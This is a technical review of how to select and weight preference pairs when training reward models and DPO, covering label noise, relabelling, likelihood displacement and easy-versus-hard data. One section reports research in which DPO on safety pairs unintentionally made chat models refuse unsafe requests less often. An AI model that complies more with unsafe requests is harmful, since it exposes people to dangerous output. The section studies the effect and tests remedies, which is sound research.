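Long before reward models existed, boosting researchers found that concentrating on misclassified examples is dangerous when some labels are wrong. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) proved that a large family of boosting methods can fail at any nonzero rate of random label noise. For each method and noise rate, they constructed a simple dataset that the method learns easily from clean labels but can't learn to better than 50% accuracy from noisy ones. Stopping early doesn't help. The family includes AdaBoost and, according to *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), methods that use the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss.

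Their construction translates directly into preference pairs. Take a linear reward with two features and four pairs with these difference vectors (chosen minus rejected):

- (1, 0), a clear pair;
- (0.02, −0.02), which occurs twice;
- (0.02, 0.1).

A reward that uses only the first feature ranks all four pairs correctly. If ten people label each pair and one of the ten is wrong, the ordinary loss is lowest at weights of about (2.5, 9.3). The clear pair then has a margin of 2.5 and the last pair 0.98, but the two identical pairs each have a margin of −0.14. This reward ranks half the pairs wrongly, even though 90% of the labels on every pair are right.

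The wrong labels on the clear pair cause this. Each has a weight of 0.92, which stops the first feature's weight from growing. That feature then gives the small pairs margins of only 0.05, so training relies on the second feature, which improves the last pair five times as fast as it harms each of the other two. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports the same mechanism in experiments, where mislabelled clear examples had relatively large weights. The noise-corrected loss would fix this example if ε were set to exactly 0.1, because the errors would cancel.

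Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) dispute the usual lesson from this result in *What killed the Convex Booster?* They show that the linear model is at fault, because boosted decision trees and other flexible models learn the best predictor from the same noisy data with the same kind of loss. A model that can fit each pair separately follows the majority of that pair's labels.

This is only partly reassuring for neural reward models. The argument depends on the assumptions that training covers every possible input and that most labels for each one are correct despite the noise. With only one label per pair, there is no majority, and a flexible model can memorise the wrong label. The boosting result is therefore a direct warning for linear rewards like the one in Patel and colleagues' theory. For large networks, memorisation is the more likely danger, and upweighting misclassified pairs encourages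 it.

### Choosing pairs whose loss can still fall

A pair with a high loss is worth training on only if the model can learn it. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022) measures this with a second model, trained on separate data:

reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under the second model.

Training then selects the examples with the highest reducible loss. Suppose the current model gives the egg pair a loss of 1.3 and the second model gives it 0.2. The difference is 1.1, so training selects the pair. A pair with a randomly reversed label might have losses of 2.0 and 2.1, so training skips it. Training also skips an easy pair with a loss of 0.05 under both models. In an earlier version of the work, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) found that the high-loss examples other methods select are typically noisy, while easy examples provide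 less information.

This rule fits the three-way distinction better than a margin does, because a high current loss alone doesn't count as evidence of a useful mistake. It protects against random labelling errors, but it has two weaknesses for preference data. If the second model is bad at arithmetic, correctly labelled arithmetic pairs will have a high loss under both models, and training will skip them. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the second model will learn that bias, so training will select pairs that teach it.

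### Relabelling

Rechecking apparent failures is the most reliable remedy in principle, but it depends on who does the checking. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026, *VA-Judger*) tested a judge model against human preferences while building a reward model for generated video with sound. Their easy pairs came from different generators with clearly different quality, while their hard pairs came from the same generator and prompt with different random seeds. In pilots of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with humans on 80% of the easy pairs but only 60% of the hard ones.

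With 200 pairs, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%, so the judge did only somewhat better than chance. Huang and colleagues therefore had people label all 9,146 hard pairs. They still used Gemini to write explanations, but for supervised training they kept only the 4,436 that matched both the human choice and the human reasons for it. This probably removed many of the hardest pairs, since a pair was kept only if the judge reached the human answer. The low agreement shows that a judge that works on easy pairs can be a poor substitute for people on hard ones. It doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because people may disagree with one another on such close pairs.

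*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the best example of combining hard-example mining with relabelling. Its developers first find the model's mistakes on pairs that people have verified, where a disagreement is much more likely to be the model's error. They then retrieve similar pairs from unverified data. If the model gives a verified pair's label probability p, they retrieve up to 8 pairs when p is 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. A pair at p = 0.6 brings in 4 others and a pair at 0.9 brings in 1. Language models relabel the retrieved pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples, before any are used in training.

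The developers also reversed the labels of pairs that their checks had rejected and added them back, which improved the reward model at every stage. The larger amount of data probably doesn't explain this, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the initial model.

A careful check can make a hard pair worth training on, but a quick second opinion adds little. In an ablation of one round, relabelling by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison of human methods, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Guidelines for each pair raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines, code execution and a strict protocol raised it to 74.2.

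## When emphasis on hard pairs destabilises training

Emphasising hard pairs too strongly can destabilise training even when their labels are correct. Good responses can lose probability, gradients can become noisier, the model can collapse to a trivial solution, and two runs of the same recipe can produce very different results.

The evidence that emphasising hard pairs destabilises training is much stronger for DPO than for separate reward models. A language model trained with DPO gives every response a probability, so training can make good responses less likely, and experiments have shown this in several models. A separate reward model only gives scores, so it can't fail in this way. For reward models, the evidence is mostly arithmetic about gradients, a few ablations and an analogy with face recognition.

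### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. In the egg example, the reference model gives the ten-minute answer a log probability of −12 and the four-minute answer −9. Suppose training changes these to −13 and −15. The reward margin rises from 0 to β × (−1 − (−6)) = 5β, so the loss falls. But the ten-minute answer, which is correct, is now 37% as likely as before. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, such as "Six minutes."

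Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

#### Why both probabilities can fall

The mechanism is easiest to see when each response is a single token. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector h and gives every token z in its vocabulary a score W_z · h, where W_z is a vector belonging to that token. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) with respect to h is W_chosen − W_rejected, so a training step moves h in that direction. Each token's score changes in proportion to

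W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected).

The step therefore changes the scores of all tokens, including those outside the pair. As an invented example, suppose training teaches the model to prefer "No", with vector (2, 1), over "Never", with vector (3, 0). The first number in each vector measures how negative the word is, and the second measures how common it is. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, 1), and the step adds half of this difference to h.

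| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 70% | 32% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −1.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +1.5 | 20% | 67% |

The step raises the odds of "No" against "Never" from 7 to 19, as the loss is designed to do. But both words are negative, and much of the difference between them is that "No" is less negative. "Yes" lies further in that direction, so it gains the most.

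Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log probability falls faster the larger this sum is:

W_chosen · W_rejected + Σ π(z) W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected),

where the sum runs over all other tokens. The first term is large when the two tokens have similar vectors. The second is large when likely alternatives lie in the direction that separates them.

Upweighting the loss on such a pair makes its steps larger relative to those from other pairs, which should make displacement worse. This is an inference from the formula, since the experiments used ordinary DPO and its variants without extra weights.

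#### Experiments with one-token answers

To test this, Razin and colleagues used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
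|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. The last row has the largest fall but is benign, because the model still agrees with the statement.

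These experiments rule out some earlier explanations. Displacement doesn't require long responses or a large dataset, and it also occurred in models that had no initial fine-tuning. But training repeatedly on one prompt is an extreme setting, so the numbers don't measure how large the effect is in ordinary use.

#### The CHES score

A longer response has a hidden vector at every position. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors for the chosen response and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

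CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If H⁺ is (3, 1), the score is 14 − 10 = 4 when H⁻ is (4, 2) and 1 − 10 = −9 when H⁻ is (1, −2). Razin and colleagues derive the score by treating the hidden vectors as free parameters and setting a group of coefficients to 1, although the true coefficients can lie anywhere between −2 and 2.

Two identical responses score zero, and a pair scores higher only if H⁻ extends further than H⁺ in the direction of H⁺. The sums for longer responses include more vectors, so high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response. A length-normalised version avoids this by using averages instead of sums.

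On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues took 512 pairs from each of five points in the CHES ranking and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, except in the lowest-scoring group, where it rose. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted the falls.

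CHES measures how similar the hidden embeddings of a pair's two responses are, not how close their rewards are. At the first step of DPO every pair has a margin of zero, but CHES scores already vary widely. Filtering out pairs with small margins could therefore miss the pairs most likely to cause displacement.

#### A model that learned to refuse less

The most worrying result comes from an attempt to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model marked which responses were refusals. A refusal ranked above a compliant answer, and a reward model ranked the pair if both responses were of the same type.

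DPO on these pairs made both models refuse less. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs are true ties on safety, and picking their winners at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers. No label favoured compliance over refusal, so the drop doesn't depend on mislabelled pairs.

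Razin and colleagues compared two remedies:

- **A supervised term.** This adds a multiple of −log π(chosen) to the loss, so a fall in the chosen response's probability raises the loss.
- **Filtering by CHES.** This keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores.

Both prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, while keeping more brought the drop back.

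This is good evidence for filtering in this setting, though the filtering may not require CHES. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest CHES scores, so the filter may have worked mainly by finding pairs whose labels concerned safety. Those pairs could be found directly from the judge's marks. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction following, and they don't claim that displacement is always harmful.

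### Later explanations and remedies

A single pair can cause displacement, and other pairs can add to it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also changes the probability of responses with similar meanings. With many pairs, the updates interfere with one another. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it may cause displacement.

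Later work mostly proposes remedies rather than repeating the refusal experiment. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for versions of the DPO loss that resist displacement.

The supervised term is still common. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used one and reports that it largely prevented the fall in the probability of chosen responses, but included no run without the term, so the fall might not have happened without it either. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, MixDPO did better than both DPO with a supervised term and DPOP, a loss that adds a penalty when a chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference model.

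#### Learning from close pairs without a preference loss

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep the close pairs but don't use the DPO loss on them. They call a pair noisy if the two responses have similar log probabilities, with a cutoff of 3. Their method, ComPO, first trains with DPO on the other pairs, then processes small batches of noisy pairs as follows:

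1. Make 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer.
2. For each change, check whether it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.
3. Combine the results into one direction, and drop all but its largest entries.
4. Update the model in that direction if more than 20% of the changes passed the check.

The DPO loss can reward changes that lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, and the check in step 2 rejects these changes. In one example, the chosen response's log probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728, while the rejected response's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

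| Model | DPO, all pairs | DPO without noisy pairs | ComPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Dropping the noisy pairs made almost no difference to DPO. This suggests that close pairs, at least by this measure, do little damage in ordinary chat training, even if they can be dangerous in safety training.

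ComPO's gains are less certain. The 26.2% for Mistral Instruct is the best of five runs, which averaged 25.0% with a standard deviation of 0.9. The best run is 2 points above DPO's reported score, but the average is only 0.9 points above it. On Arena-Hard, the same model scored 14.4% with DPO and 10.5% with ComPO.

#### Differences between runs

Many claimed improvements to DPO are no larger than the variation between runs. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, including DPOP and FocalPO, and planned five runs of each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO on school mathematics after a correction for multiple comparisons.

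The study can't rule out moderate gains. The best version was 4 points ahead of DPO but missed the corrected threshold. A software bug kept the random seed from changing the order of the data, so many of the supposedly separate runs were identical. After Li fixed the bug, DPO's standard deviation was 0.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter one, although the second figure comes from only two runs.

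The most direct evidence for separate reward models comes from Patel and colleagues, whose failure-aware versions varied more between seeds. This fits the idea that extra weight on failures makes training less predictable, but the evidence is from small models on one task.

### The noise that extra weight adds

When some pairs count much more than others, the result depends on fewer pairs. Effective sample size measures this loss:

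n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is a pair's weight. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the model appeared to misclassify 180. If training gives those pairs ten times the usual weight, the weights sum to 2,620 and their squares sum to 18,820. The effective sample size is then 2,620² / 18,820, or about 365.

| Weight on the 180 pairs | Effective sample size | Increase in random error |
|---|---|---|
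| 1 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 904 | 5% |
| 5 | 556 | 34% |
| 10 | 365 | 66% |
| 100 | 197 | 125% |

Doubling the weight on hard pairs adds little noise, but a tenfold weight makes a batch of 64 pairs about as noisy as an ordinary batch of 23. Sampling the hard pairs ten times as often, instead of multiplying their loss, avoids the extra noise within each batch. But the final reward still depends heavily on the same 180 pairs, so any peculiarity in them has a large effect.

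The formula assumes that all pairs start with equally large gradients, but under the Bradley–Terry loss they don't. If the 180 pairs have margins of −1 and the rest have margins of 1, ordinary training already has an effective sample size of about 800. Giving the 180 pairs ten times the weight reduces it to about 240.

Extra weight on hard pairs can also make the steps too large. In this second calculation, it makes the total gradient weight 4.4 times as large. Dividing the weights by their average fixes this, and optimisers such as Adam largely compensate for it by rescaling their updates.

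The overall scale of the weights can matter a lot. When Xie and colleagues removed the running average that keeps NormBT's weights on a steady scale, accuracy on reasoning pairs fell to 65.0%, about 10 points below ordinary training. They attribute the drop to drift in the size of the representations during training. This result is the clearest case of upweighting damaging a separate reward model, though NormBT selects pairs by similarity, not by whether the model misclassifies them.

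#### Large errors on unimportant pairs

A badly misclassified pair can have a large gradient even when its two options are almost equally good. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tasks such as choosing which customers to visit on a route, where a program can compute the true reward of each solution exactly.

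| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gap | 10 | 0.01 |
| Log probability of better solution minus worse | 0.01 | −50 |
| Probability the model gives to the correct preference | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 2.58 |
| Weight in the gradient | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The probabilities come from multiplying the log probability differences by 0.05. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pairs like the second can dominate the gradient. This is an exaggeration for ordinary training, where the second pair has less than twice the weight of the first. But if a developer upweights misclassified pairs tenfold, the second pair has more than 18 times the weight of the first, although classifying it correctly would improve the reward by only 0.01.

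Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

1 + λ × (reward gap) / (average reward gap).

With λ = 1, the first pair's weight rises to 1.50 and the second's stays near 0.93. The training version also adds a copy of every pair, with the label flipped and a weight of 1. This gives each pair a finite target margin, which is close to zero for near-equal solutions, much as in tie training.

This weighting consistently beat unweighted training in experiments on several routing and packing problems. The result supports using the size of the true gap when it is known exactly, but ratings of chat responses are a much noisier substitute.

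### When weights stop mattering

Extra weight can also have almost no lasting effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them.

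The reason is that the logistic loss behaves like e^(−Δ) when margins are large. Since

w · e^(−Δ) = e^(−(Δ − log w)),

multiplying the loss by 10 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 10, or 2.3. This matters a lot when margins are near 2 but hardly at all when they are near 50. If the model can fit every training example, margins keep growing, so any fixed weight eventually becomes unimportant. In linear models, training then approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position, so ordinary training ends up concentrating on hard examples anyway.

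*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this effect. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the negative result to methods that adjust the weights during training. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier evidence that weights stop mattering came only from losses with exponential tails. The Bradley–Terry loss has such a tail, so the result could apply to reward models.

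#### Regularisation and early stopping

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restores some of the importance weights' influence because it stops margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, doesn't limit margins and didn't restore that influence. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that even L2 made little difference on separable synthetic data. The results may differ because of the strength of the penalty, since the 2022 paper found that regularisation helps only when it is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data.

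Preference training usually stops long before the weights stop mattering. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually train it for three or four. DPO runs often use a single pass, and in the reward models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained, about a quarter of the training pairs still had negative average margins. Extra weight on hard pairs will therefore affect the result in such runs.

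It also keeps its influence if several annotators disagree about the same pair, because no reward can satisfy both labels.

Dropping data has a more lasting effect than reweighting it. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples from one class, the classifier's predictions shifted towards the other class, and giving the remaining examples extra weight didn't correct this. Discarding hard pairs may therefore change the final reward even in a long training run where upweighting them would have changed little.

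### Collapse in face recognition

Concentrating on the hardest examples can also make a model stop distinguishing anything. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin ran into this problem with FaceNet, a 2015 face recognition system that turns each photograph into a vector. Training compares a photograph with another of the same person and with one of a different person. If the squared distances are a and b, the loss is

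L = max(0, a − b + 0.2).

For a given photograph, the hardest negative is the photograph of a different person whose vector is closest to its own. Schroff and colleagues found that always choosing the hardest negative could make the model collapse early in training, so that it gave every photograph the same vector.

Making all vectors identical can lower the loss. Suppose the distance a is 1.0 and the distance b for the hardest negative is 0.6, so the loss is 0.6. If all vectors become identical, both distances are zero and the loss falls to 0.2. The gradient is then also zero, so training can't easily separate the vectors again.

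FaceNet avoided collapse by choosing semi-hard negatives, which are further from the anchor photograph than the matching photograph is, but still within the margin. When the negative's distance b is 1.1, the loss is 0.1, and collapse would raise it.

Reward models face part of the same problem. A model that collapses to giving every response the same reward has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, which is lower than the loss on any misclassified pair. In ordinary training, the 180 pairs at a margin of −1 and the 820 at a margin of 1 have an average loss of 0.49, so collapse would raise it. With tenfold weight on the 180 pairs, the weighted average is 1.00, and collapse would lower it. Collapse starts to reduce the average loss when the weight on those pairs exceeds about 2.8.

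A reward model can recover from collapse more easily than FaceNet can. When all rewards are equal, each pair still has a gradient weight of 0.5, so training separates the rewards again unless the gradients from different pairs cancel. The face recognition result is therefore weak evidence that upweighting hard pairs will make a reward model collapse, but it is still a reason to keep easy pairs in the training data, as failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning does.

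### Which safeguards have been tested

Adding a supervised loss term and filtering pairs by CHES score have the best direct evidence, but both address likelihood displacement in DPO. There is less evidence for the usual safeguards for upweighting hard pairs.

Decaying weights make sense in theory because the effective sample size recovers as the weights shrink. Patel and colleagues used them but did no run with a constant weight for comparison. The closest test is the PLC-DPO ablation, in which removing the gradual start sharply lowered the win rate. This shows that timing can matter a great deal, but the ablation tested delaying an intervention rather than phasing one out.

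The ordinary loss already caps the weight on each pair. FocalPO reduces the largest weights further, and it usually beat DPO. Xie and colleagues tested gradient clipping, which limits the size of a whole update, on an ordinary reward model. Clipping raised the average RewardBench score from 72.3% to 72.7%, a difference small enough to be noise. None of these tests combines a cap with explicit upweighting.

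**Semi-hard selection** would choose pairs that the reward model ranks correctly but by too small a margin. The InternLM2 loss is similar, but has no published ablation. Qi and colleagues got a poor result from the hardest 5% of SHP, which suggests that the hardest pairs are a bad choice by themselves but doesn't directly test semi-hard selection.

Curricula move from easy pairs to hard ones. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the order of the easy pairs mattered little, and the curriculum only delayed the drop in performance until training reached the difficult pairs.

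## Why studies of easy and hard data disagree

Two studies rank preference pairs by difficulty in nearly the same way but favor opposite ends of the ranking. Qi and colleagues got better results from the hardest tenth than from a random tenth, while Gao and colleagues got their best results from the easiest half. These results could both be true, because Gao and colleagues compared against the full dataset rather than a random subset. But they also found that the hardest pairs made performance worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those pairs are the most useful for training.

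The studies also differ in which model measures difficulty, what share of the data they keep, what they train, how large the trained model is, and how they test it. None of these differences explains the disagreement by itself.

### Different measures of difficulty

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also favour easy pairs but select them differently. They train a reward model on all the pairs, compute the absolute value of each reward margin, and train a new reward model on the pairs with the largest values, which can include pairs the first model misranks by a wide margin.

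| Reward margin | Qi and colleagues: lowest margins | Gao and colleagues: lowest loss | Lin, Lu and colleagues: largest absolute margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| 0 | Keep only if there is room | Usually drop | Drop |
| 3 | Drop | Keep | Keep |

Lin, Lu and colleagues therefore keep badly misclassified pairs, as Qi and colleagues do. Their experiments test whether dropping near-ties helps but don't test the effect of dropping misclassified pairs.

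Misclassified pairs are common enough for this to matter. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score the pairs in four open datasets, including UltraFeedback. The model's scores matched only 70–80% of the labels, so 20–30% of the pairs had negative margins. The tenth of the pairs with the lowest margins would therefore all be misclassified under that model, and any near-ties among them would have margins just below zero.

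Lin, Lu and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogue data and three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They ran RLHF with each reward model, then had GPT-4 compare the language model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses on 512 test examples. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest absolute margins | Share kept by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
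| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Each subset result is the best from several subset sizes, which biases the comparison with the full data in the subsets' favor. But the random subsets had the same advantage, and selecting pairs by margin still beat random selection by 6 to 9 points. Selection by margin also helped in DPO, where the win rate was 73.6% with 60% of the pairs and 66.8% with all of them.

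The new reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as the old ones. They gave the test labels a higher average probability, but training on wide margins could cause this just by making a model more confident. The benefit appeared only after RLHF, so a study that measures only a reward model's accuracy could miss it.

Unreliable labels probably explain much of the gain. When GPT-4 relabelled 512 training pairs, it agreed with fewer than half of the original labels for the 20% of pairs with the smallest absolute margins, compared with 83% for the 20% with the largest.

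The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. It measures the squared difference between the loss from one label and the average loss over many labels. For a pair whose true margin is Δ, that difference is

[Δ · σ(−Δ)]².

This quantity is 0 for an exact tie, peaks at 0.08 near a margin of 1.3, and falls to 0.02 at a margin of 3. Exact ties are harmless by this criterion because both possible labels give the same loss, but the direction of the gradient still depends on a label chosen at random. The published formula obscures this because it averages the two factors separately. Its conclusion therefore depends on the first factor, which shrinks as margins grow, and omits the second, which increases.

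### Difficulty under an oracle

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues address the dispute most directly. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true reward of every response, and define an easy pair as one with a wide gap between the two rewards. Their measure of difficulty is therefore free of the errors that an imperfect reward model would introduce.

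The researchers compared easier and harder pairs in reward model training, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Easier pairs consistently gave better results with all three methods, particularly with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the post-training compute. The advantage remained when the researchers made the reward estimates noisy.

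This is the best evidence that pairs with a small true gap are poor training data, but it isn't evidence against training on a model's mistakes. The egg pair would count as easy by the oracle's measure because one answer is wrong, but failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning would classify it as a failure if the current model scored the two answers equally. Both recommendations would then favour training on this pair, even though one favours "easy" data and the other "hard".

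Experiments with an oracle also can't show how far to trust human labels. An oracle gives one preference for each pair, whereas people may disagree over matters of taste. Noise in the estimates partly simulates human error, but people also make systematic errors. If a judge favours long answers, two equally good answers of very different length will get a wide rating gap. A developer who selects wide gaps would then collect the pairs on which the judge is most biased. *Less is More* (2025), which also selects pairs with large margins for DPO, tries to limit such errors by combining several reward signals.

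### Variation among sampled responses

A developer who can sample many responses has to decide which prompts to use and which two responses to compare. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts by how much their responses differ. They sample five responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model r, and compute the preference variance, which is the average of

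[σ(r_i − r_j) − ½]²

over all pairs of responses. It is zero if all the scores are equal and can't exceed 0.25. Unlike the gap between the best and worst responses, it depends on every score. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 give a variance of 0.09, while rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 0.13, although the gap is 4 in both cases.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest variance. These models scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on a random half. On UltraFeedback's original pairs, training on the top tenth of prompts by variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full data, but this experiment had no random tenth for comparison. Selecting by variance beat selecting by reward gap in all six comparisons, but only by 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the two measures probably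 identify much the same prompts.

Qi and colleagues also base their argument on gradient size, but they prefer pairs with small gaps because they count the gradient from a single label. When a tied pair has many labels that split evenly, the gradients cancel.

Guo and colleagues' theorem omits this condition. It states that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance under the current model. But all implicit rewards start at zero in DPO, so this variance does too. The bound would then make every gradient zero, and training could never start. The bound can hold at the start of training only if the labels favour neither response on average. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

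Yu, Yuan and colleagues, in *R.I.P*, start from nearly the opposite assumption, that poor prompts produce responses with high variance and low quality. They filter prompts by the quality of the rejected response and by the reward gap, and report large gains. Both views are plausible. In an example from Guo and colleagues, responses to a request for help with hacking range from refusals to harmful instructions, and a model should learn that difference. Responses to a vague question may vary just as much because each is based on a different guess at what the question means. Variance can't distinguish the two cases, but checking the quality of the rejected response might.

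In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the choice of responses instead. They drew 200 responses to each prompt and tested 21 ways of pairing a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one on four models. Training worked best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average reward, rather than when it was the lowest-scoring response available. Pairs with a narrow reward gap did badly, scoring 34.6 in one case compared with 48.2 for a better pairing.

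If rewards follow a bell curve, the worst of 5 responses is about 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. Pairs that use the worst response as the rejected one, which is common practice, therefore get much easier as the number of samples grows. With 200 samples they are easier than is ideal, even in a study that finds narrow gaps harmful.

### Hard prompts and model size

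Difficulty can also be a property of the prompt. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) call a prompt hard if ten sampled responses have a low average reward. This measure seems to track difficulty in practice, although it is dubious in theory because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how rewards compare across prompts. When GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 800 prompts, its ratings fell in the same quarter as the average reward in more than 85% of cases.

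The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained with DPO on either the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts or the same number of prompts from the rest.

| Starting model | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Xiao, Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model can cope with hard prompts. Size can't explain the difference between the Tulu and Llama models, because both have 8 billion parameters. The Llama model had a higher win rate before this training (23.8% compared with 18.1%), and earlier training may matter as much as size. Each model also learned from its own responses, so the training pairs differed.

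Replacing the chosen responses to hard prompts with better ones, drawn from more samples or from a 70-billion-parameter model, didn't meaningfully raise the length-corrected win rate. Xiao, Kim and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model's capacity is the limit. Another possibility is that the reward model judges answers to hard prompts less reliably.

Other evidence does link the effect of difficulty to model size. Gao and colleagues found that the best share of data to train on grew with model size, and Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage of easy pairs was largest in small models. *CircuitLens* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning on mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from unfamiliar problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more from familiar ones.

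Yet model size makes the original disagreement harder to explain. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model with only 2 billion parameters, so easy pairs should have worked better.

### The share of data kept

Small subsets from either end of the difficulty ranking have beaten full datasets, so the share of data kept doesn't determine which end works better. A random tenth can also beat the full dataset, so a random subset of the same size is a better control than all the data.

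Xiao, Kim and colleagues compared the easiest 30% of prompts with a random 30% and with the full set. On AlpacaEval 2, the Tulu model scored 38.9% with the easiest prompts, 33.5% with the random ones and 34.4% with all of them. The gain over the full set is probably overstated, because 30% was the best of the shares they tried on that benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 40.1% with the easiest prompts and 38.8% with all of them.

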